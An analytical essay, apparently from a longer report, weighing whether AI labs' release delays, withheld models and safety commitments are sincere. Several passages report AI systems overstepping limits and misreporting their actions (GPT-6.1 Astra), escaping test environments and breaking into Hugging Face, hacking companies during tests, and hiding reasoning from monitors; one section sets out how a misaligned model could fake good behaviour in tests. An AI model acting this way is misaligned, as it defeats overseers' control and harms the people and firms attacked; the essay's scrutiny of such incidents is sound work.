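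The June release is a better test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, sold at the same price, so answering a request probably takes about as much computing power with either. If computing power were the only constraint, Anthropic would have had no reason to sell Fable 5 to everybody and keep Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. A shortage may have lengthened the delay between April and June, but it doesn't explain why only vetted organisations got the unrestricted version afterwards.

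The credits are weaker evidence. A company short of chips would rather sell capacity than give it away, but the $100 million in credits was a maximum, and Anthropic presumably valued them at list price rather than at cost. By June investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). A cynical company worth that much could easily have afforded the credits for the publicity.

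### Who got access

Several of the launch partners were commercially important to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that a better bug-finder would improve. But a company concerned only with protecting people would also have wanted Microsoft, Apple and Google, because their operating systems and browsers run on most of the world's computers. The choice of well-known partners is therefore consistent with every explanation in the table except perhaps a shortage of chips.

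The less famous beneficiaries are more useful for judging Anthropic's sincerity. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which have little money to spend on AI. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations from 15 countries, including power, healthcare and communications companies and nonprofits that write widely used code. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. Anthropic may have had security reasons, but without the names outsiders can't check whether the places went to those who needed the model most or to the best customers.

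Favouritism is also hard to reconcile with the June shutdown, because Amazon, one of Anthropic's most important partners, found the jailbreak that led the government to act.

It is harder to dismiss the milder complaint that access to Claude Mythos favoured large companies, even if Anthropic never intended it to. Large companies have security teams that can check and fix thousands of flaws, and small open-source projects usually don't, so the same access was much more useful to a bank than to a volunteer maintaining a small project.

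### What ended the delay

Amodei dated the delay from February to June and listed it among decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. The four months probably overstate the sacrifice, because every lab needs some time to test a new model and prepare it for customers. How long Anthropic would have needed anyway isn't public.

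The size of the loss also depends on the competition. DeepLearning.AI argued in its article that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model outperformed the others, since customers could not get anything better elsewhere. That is true of sales during the delay, but Anthropic's lead was shrinking, and Ding's model implies that a public warning can encourage rivals to close the gap. Anthropic probably did give something up, but it was worth less than four months of sales. An insincere lab might have accepted the same loss if it valued the publicity highly enough.

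The changes Anthropic made before the general release are better evidence against pure marketing. Its safeguards sent requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some of those requests were harmless. Biologists and chemists lost access to Fable 5 for most of their work. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, and Anthropic said this change "carries real costs" for it with those customers. A company interested only in appearances would have chosen safeguards that its customers hardly noticed.

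The safeguards also seem to have worked fairly well. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Both results come from Anthropic's own announcement, though Anthropic had little reason to mention the institute's progress if it only wanted to reassure people.

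The timing of Anthropic's staffing is less flattering. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It had said in April that it needed better safeguards for a general release, so it's fair to ask why it waited until May to add the staff. It may not have known earlier how much work was left, or it may have hurried once the delay became expensive. Hurrying would not show that it was insincere, since a lab that cares about both safety and sales would add staff to finish the safeguards sooner.

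The other is the timing. Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion the day after it disclosed a confidential filing to sell shares, and it released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. Perhaps the safeguards happened to be ready just when the company most wanted good news. An outsider would learn much more from knowing what Anthropic would have done if the June tests had gone badly.

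If the alarm was marketing, it was risky. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, wrote that no company had had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". The government's stated concern was the jailbreak, but officials would understandably worry about a jailbreak of a model whose maker had spent two months describing how dangerous such models were. Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, so the shutdown shows that the warnings hurt the company, but not that it knowingly accepted that risk.

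The danger was at least partly real. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. This weakens the charge that the company invented a threat, though an accurate warning can still be good publicity. The best interpretation of the nine weeks is probably that Anthropic was willing to delay a valuable product for the sake of safeguards, though its lead and the attention it received reduced what it lost by waiting.

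### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began a trusted-access programme for its cyber-capable models in February, two months before Glasswing, and expanded it shortly after Anthropic's announcement. Ding cautions that the public record can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. Under OpenAI's approach, which Axios called similar to Anthropic's, only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access.

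OpenAI sold models such as GPT-5.5 to the public and gave vetted users extra freedom, while Anthropic at first kept its best model from the public. By June 9 the two companies had much the same arrangement, with a restricted version for everyone and a freer one for approved users. Because OpenAI was taking similar precautions, Altman's criticism can only have been about how Anthropic presented its own.

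Trusted access reveals little about either company's sincerity now that both offer it. It reduces misuse, but also lets a lab charge security professionals for abilities it can't safely sell to everyone. Anthropic made trusted access a regular service on October 6, with three levels covering its most capable models.

Anthropic's nine-week delay remains the main difference, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI. OpenAI may not have had a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview in April, in which case it faced no comparable decision. A fair comparison would need a case in which both companies had equally dangerous models and only one waited.

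### Did defenders use the head start?

Giving Mythos to defenders first apparently helped large companies. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Opus 4.6. Outsiders can check little of this. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Glasswing* that the repairs partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software never appear in Anthropic's public figures.

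The record is more open, and much worse, for open-source software. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. Openwall (2026) preserves the totals for reports and patches from May, which can be set beside those Anthropic (2026) gave in November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
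| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, published a harsher assessment on November 9, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Since early September, the number of fixes had risen by just 15, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure".

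Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's own numbers. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, and that only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. So maintainers had in fact patched about 400 of the 4,866. The same mismatch affects the trend. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) pointed out in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the two months in which VulnCheck counted 15, so fixing was slow but had not stalled.

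*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's findings on November 11, when Anthropic had not answered a request for comment. At the end of the month, Anthropic repeated the figures of 5,087 reports and 629 patches, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Comparing fixes with the 37,966 possible flaws is unfair to Anthropic, because its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as everything Claude suspected before anyone checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. That figure is generous, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tended to overstate how severe flaws were. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September,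 Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight. There are too few people to confirm that each flaw is real, write a patch and make sure that it doesn't break anything else, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real ones of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

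From May to November, maintainers patched a little over three of the reported flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the roughly 4,460 reports still open on November 2, even if Claude found nothing new. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are mistaken, but a lab that waited for every patch before releasing a model would in practice never release it. When Anthropic published its update in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. It released Fable 5 less than three weeks later, relying on the safeguards to stop people from using the model to exploit the rest.

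The backlog is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than VulnCheck's criticism suggests, because the company can't make volunteers work faster. But it can decide how much to spend on helping them. In April it offered up to $100 million in use of its own product and $4 million in cash to open-source groups, although the same announcement listed sorting reports and automating patches among the problems to be solved. A company that mainly wanted to get flaws fixed might have spent more of that money on people. Anthropic has since formed a partnership to help maintainers process reports, so it may simply have underestimated the problem.

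VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that defenders found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

Anthropic predicted in April that other developers would soon have similar capabilities. In October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, which are working ways to use a software flaw. If that is right, defenders had a head start of about six months before a model outside Anthropic's control nearly caught up. The statement supports Anthropic's case for caution, but it is a poor advertisement because customers learn from it that a competitor is almost as good.

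From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, before technical details of high- and critical-severity flaws can become public. The change makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with another model, but it will put more pressure on maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle.

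## What do other withheld models show, if labs still use them internally?

Mythos is one of several models that labs have built and then released late, in part or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic withheld the first Claude from the public in 2022. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A month later the Chinese lab Moonshot AI deliberately made its Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it. The labs gave up very different amounts in these four decisions, partly because a lab can keep using a model that nobody else has.

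### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types. At first it published only a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), saying it feared people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion, to produce spam and fake news in bulk. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

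The delay in releasing GPT-2 cost OpenAI little revenue, since it didn't open its first commercial service until 2020. Some researchers accused the company of hype, but the attention may have helped a lab that needed money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, though no public evidence connects the investment to GPT-2.

OpenAI used the delay to work with outside researchers on possible misuse. When it released the full model, it also published a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. From then on, withholding OpenAI's version did little to stop anyone determined to misuse the model.

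Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, roughly nine to twelve months after training it. Anthropic cited the narrower gap between Claude and the best public models as the main change. This sequence is consistent with its stated wish not to speed up AI progress, but also with a wish to enter the very large market that ChatGPT had just revealed.

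Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote the CSET brief that describes this delay as a costly signal. She had no commercial reason to praise a competitor. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a huge opportunity to launch the first popular chatbot. But a decision shows what a company values only through what it expected to give up at the time, and in 2022 even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular. The brief's summary warns that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and the Claude delay may be an example.

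Some critics also doubt that the delay slowed anyone down. They suspect that OpenAI staff knew about Claude and developed ChatGPT partly in response. No public evidence settles this, and OpenAI made its own decision to launch. If the critics are right, Anthropic's restraint was less effective than it seemed, but it could still have been sincere.

### A cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and on another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on September 28, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier that day. This sequence counts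 slightly in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted publicity for its caution would probably have announced the cancellation itself.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because customers already had other new models to buy. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers did miss out on a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product as well as a danger, so a cynical company might have cancelled it to avoid angry customers and lawsuits.

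Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He found it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He thought OpenAI was right, but noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

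By late November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Good scores on the same two tests wouldn't prove that OpenAI had solved the problem. In the same collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

### A weakened model

Moonshot AI changed its model instead of the release date. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately through the company's apps and API, and that the company would publish the weights by November 4, which it did. Publishing weights is a more serious step than selling access, because anyone can then modify the model and the company can't recall it.

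Moonshot hadn't set out to teach the model to hack, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability grew with further training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained with the security material and tasks left in succeeded on 90.5% of the tests, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%.

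The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points it had gained, or about a sixth. Independent evidence also supports the low starting point, since CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored K3 at 32% on a different test of writing exploits.

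Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). In the company's own test, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so curbing Kimi's hacking ability took its score from above that rival's to below it. Moonshot's principle is weak because it sets no fixed limit. Whenever other labs release better hacking models, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one and still follow the principle.

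The sacrifice was probably small. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, and far more customers pay for coding than for writing exploits. To measure the sacrifice properly, an outsider would need the unfiltered version's score on ordinary coding.

Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities. Filtering the data and training the model must have taken longer than a week, so the proposal alone doesn't explain the decision, though Moonshot may have expected it. The company was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

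In December the UK's AI Security Institute published an independent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners in June. Kimi was the first model with public weights to do so. The result is consistent with Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier, since Anthropic had stronger models by then. But anyone could now download roughly what Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general use five months earlier. Moonshot's commitment may be sincere, but the company has shown itself willing to sacrifice only a little for it.

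| Model | What the lab held back | For how long | Likely cost to the lab | What changed before release | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | Almost 9 months for the full model | Low: nothing to sell yet | Studies of misuse, a detector | Outsiders could copy it in about 6 months |
| First Claude | The whole model | About 9–12 months | High in hindsight, lower in prospect | Public models caught up | Chatbots had a huge market |
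| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Permanently, but a successor came within 2 months | Moderate: OpenAI had other new models | OpenAI released a different model | Little: the information released didn't show how likely it was to cause harm |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Some hacking ability | No delay to the launch; weights within 12 days | Low | Moonshot filtered the training data | It matched Mythos 5 in AISI's test |

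### What a lab gains by keeping a model to itself

The main objection to treating delays as evidence is that a lab can withhold a model from others while using it for its own research. Anthropic did this openly with the first Claude. Moonshot may still have the version of Kimi that scored 90.5%.

A lab can use a model internally whether or not it releases it, so internal use doesn't by itself reduce what the lab loses by delaying. But a delay gives the lab exclusive use, which keeps competitors from using the model in their research or training their own models on its outputs. The lab can also devote to research the computing power that customers would have used.

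In the earlier invented example, only the sincere lab delayed, because the insincere one would have lost 15 by delaying. If exclusive use of the model is worth more than 15, the insincere lab also gains from delaying, and the delay no longer distinguishes the two.

Exclusive use of a model is probably worth much more to a lab now than it was in 2022. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for over 150 years. Labs can also use their models more heavily than customers do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the $200-a-month subscription with the highest limit allows in that time.

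A lab can also advertise an unreleased model's abilities by publicizing its mathematical results, so it may keep the marketing value of a launch without selling access to the model.

### Whether withholding makes people safer

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that delaying a model's public release may do harm. Suppose a lab uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, which it then uses to develop another. If an early model has goals its makers didn't intend, it can pass them on to its successors. By the time the lab runs pre-release tests on a model powerful enough to seize control, those goals may be several generations old, and the model may be able to fake good behaviour in the tests. Meanwhile the public, seeing only older models, has less warning and less chance to respond. The post therefore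 recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows internal use and development.

The post's author accepts that delaying release probably reduces near-term misuse, since release makes powerful models available to people who would misuse them. Release also helps other labs speed up their research, which the author considers plausibly its biggest disadvantage. A delay might also be a first step towards slowing development itself. The author still thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but is far from confident that rules delaying release do more harm than good.

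The argument is weaker for a model whose main danger is what customers might do with it. A realistic voice-cloning model, for instance, does little harm inside a lab. The argument is stronger for a model that could speed up AI research, because the main risk then comes from internal use. A sincere lab that accepts the argument would release such a model early, and an observer who treats delays as evidence of sincerity would wrongly count the early release against it.

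In January 2025, METR identified several dangers of unreleased models. Thieves could steal one, employees could secretly misuse one, and an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. Tests just before a public launch come too late to prevent any of these.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key role and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the Hugging Face test, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. A lab may have to switch off a model's refusals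 to find out how dangerous it is, but that is a reason for stronger containment and monitoring during the test.

Mills reports that people inside both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Her sources said the latest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for human monitors. If labs did this, their most powerful models would have no release dates, and outsiders couldn't use release order to judge how labs handled them.

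Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the idea that this would be enough, telling Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses models itself. By that standard, nobody can judge a lab's caution from its public release dates alone. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, similarly said that development should be safe inside the company as well as for users. Neither statement commits its company to a particular limit on internal use.

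### Limiting internal use and delaying training

Limiting internal use should hurt a lab more than delaying a release for the same length of time, because the lab gives up some of the research advantage it would otherwise keep. One example is GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3, with much stronger protections against harmful hacking.

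The pause lasted less than four weeks and covered only part of the work. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The pause also came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had a strong interest in appearing careful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic was publicly insisting at the time that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind a competitor. The episode is moderate evidence that OpenAI would give up some research time for safety, but it doesn't indicate whether OpenAI would give up much.

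Delaying training can set a lab back more than delaying a release. A lab that postpones a release can still use the finished model, whereas postponing training leaves it without that model to use or sell, and may also delay the successors that the model would have helped to build. The delay to pre-training that Anthropic mentioned to Axios could therefore be a stronger signal of sincerity than its nine weeks with Mythos. It also follows the order that METR recommends, in which a lab secures its models before developing more powerful ones. METR points out that a lab can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, thieves can steal them even if nobody is using the model.

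Gioino reports that in September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, after disclosing that another of its agents had escaped a test environment. A pause after an escape is weaker evidence of sincerity than a delay before anything has gone wrong, because almost any company would stop to find out what had happened.

How much a lab loses by delaying training depends on what it does with its chips in the meantime. It loses a great deal if they stand idle, but may lose very little if it uses them to serve paying customers or train a different model. A lab that is short of computing power might even prefer to wait. A lab also loses nothing from a week's delay if the project was already running late.

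### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know what a company announces about internal use, and they sometimes learn more from incidents, employees or a published result that credits an unreleased model. They generally can't see how many staff use a model, what they use it for, which safeguards are on or how often managers grant exceptions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that, judging from the summer's incidents, labs' published safety tests may not represent how the models have been used.

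A delay in training is even harder to check. Outsiders may notice an unusually long gap between models, but they don't know the original schedule, whether the chips were ready or what else ran on them. Anthropic's statement would be much more informative if it included the planned and actual start dates and the security work completed in between.

A restriction on internal use is better evidence of sincerity if the lab never advertised it and it emerges later in court records or from former staff than if the lab announced it to a journalist, because an announcement can earn trust. Suppose that a lab gives up 30 units of value by restricting internal use, and that the harm averted is worth 40 to a sincere lab and 5 to an insincere one. If nobody will ever find out, only the sincere lab restricts use. If an announcement would earn trust worth 30, the insincere lab does it too and comes out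 5 ahead. But outsiders may have to wait years to learn of an unadvertised restriction, if they learn of it at all.

METR asks labs to publish their policies for deciding when to train larger models, for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for managing the risks of internal use. It also wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that staff can reveal when a lab ignores its policies. It accepts that some details should stay secret for security reasons.

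If labs also published the dates when staff first used each model and when monitoring of that use began, outsiders could calculate release lags for internal safeguards too.

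## Do labs keep their safety promises?

Outsiders rarely see what a lab does with an unreleased model, but they can read its promises and sometimes find out whether it kept them. Promises are useful evidence because a lab makes them before knowing exactly what it will have to give up to keep them. However, the lab also chooses the wording and can usually change it later.

### The White House commitments

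In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on about 76%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

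The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off at the end of 2024.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores.

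These figures measure disclosure rather than conduct. Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, and ignored leaks and journalism. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would still score zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret from potential thieves.

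Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because companies whose models produced neither automatically got full credit. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The scores are consistent with companies keeping the promises that suited them, though some of the other promises were also harder to keep or document.

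The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that promises to continue what it is already doing will have an excellent record, but that record is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety.

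The scores are also nearly two years old, and companies' positions can change quickly. Between the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and the summer 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. That index grades companies on broader criteria, so it can't be used to update these scores directly.

### Broken, rewritten, unverifiable and never tested

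Promises can fail in different ways that an average score doesn't distinguish. A lab can break a promise by not acting when the time comes, or rewrite it by changing the terms. A promise can also be unverifiable, because outsiders can't find out what happened, or untested, because the circumstances it covers haven't arisen. An untested promise is almost no evidence of sincerity, since an insincere lab would also keep a promise that requires nothing of it.

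| Promise | Made | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would give 20% of its computing power at the time to controlling superintelligence | July 2023 | The team reportedly never got close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Apparently broken, but hard to verify |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | September 2023 | Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment in February 2026 | Rewritten |
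| OpenAI would require set safeguards for dangerous models | December 2023 | From April 2025, OpenAI could relax them if a rival released a risky model | Rewritten; the new clause is apparently unused |
| OpenAI would add safeguards to models with high hacking ability | April 2025 | In February 2026, critics said a release had skipped some of them | Disputed |
| Anthropic would delay if it led the field and the danger was serious | February 2026 | It delayed Mythos, but did not stop developing models | No clear test yet |

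In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team working on superalignment, meaning the control of AI much more capable than people. The pledge was less precise than it sounded, because it did not specify how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's capacity tripled every year (an invented rate), that 20% would amount to about 0.25% of its capacity after four years.

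Even so, OpenAI seems not to have kept up with the pledge. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that management had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI could in theory have made up the difference through other safety teams by July 2027, but it had dissolved the team it created to do the work, so the pledge is closer to broken than to unverifiable.

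The clause about rivals appeared in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

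A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's refusal to provide dangerous help prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. But the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. If several labs adopted similar clauses, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. The promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used the clause.

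In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under this framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute matters legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

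OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along. But it said so publicly only when the broader rule would have applied to a model it was releasing, so the explanation had much the same effect as rewriting the rule. An internal document that gave the same interpretation before the model was ready would settle much of the dispute.

### Why the timing of a rewrite matters

Companies should sometimes change their rules, because a framework from 2023 reflects guesses about models that nobody had built, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong. But an insincere lab has no reason to drop a rule that builds trust without restricting its work, so it will keep the rule until the rule is about to restrict it.

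Imagine a rule that will force a lab to delay a valuable model after 30 months. (These figures are also invented.) A sincere lab has a 1% chance each month of discovering a real flaw and rewriting the rule, which adds up to 27% over the first 27 months and 3% over the last three. An insincere lab has a 10% chance of rewriting it in the first 27 months and a 60% chance in the last three. An observer starts at even odds:

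after an early rewrite: 27 / (27 + 10) = 73% likely to be sincere

after a late rewrite: 3 / (3 + 60) = 5% likely to be sincere

The second result probably underestimates how likely a real lab is to be sincere after a late rewrite, because staff notice a rule's flaws when they examine it most closely, which is when it is about to apply. If this raises a sincere lab's chance of a late rewrite to 20%, an observer who sees one should put the chance that the lab is sincere at 25% instead of 5%. The rewrite is still evidence against the lab's sincerity, but it is much weaker.

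It is hard to find out how close a rule was to applying, as Anthropic's case shows. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or release models beyond certain danger levels without adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

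Versions of this argument were available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Its policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic stated there that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the company had given some warning, though many readers understandably took the policy as a firm promise to pause.

The date looks suspicious because Amodei later said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month. But some staff had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the new models can't have been the original reason for it. The old policy's formal thresholds also concerned weapons and automated AI research, so Mythos's unusual hacking ability might not have triggered a pause. Anthropic still held the model back from general release until June. This is some evidence that Anthropic would delay a release without a rule requiring it,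 but not that it would stop training, which was the more demanding half of the old promise.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy contains no check that a model must pass before release. The policy does commit Anthropic to more caution if the company is ahead of its competitors, but he points out that Anthropic could change its mind about that too. This condition may seldom apply. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is likely to have less than a month's lead to use for safety research when it matters most.

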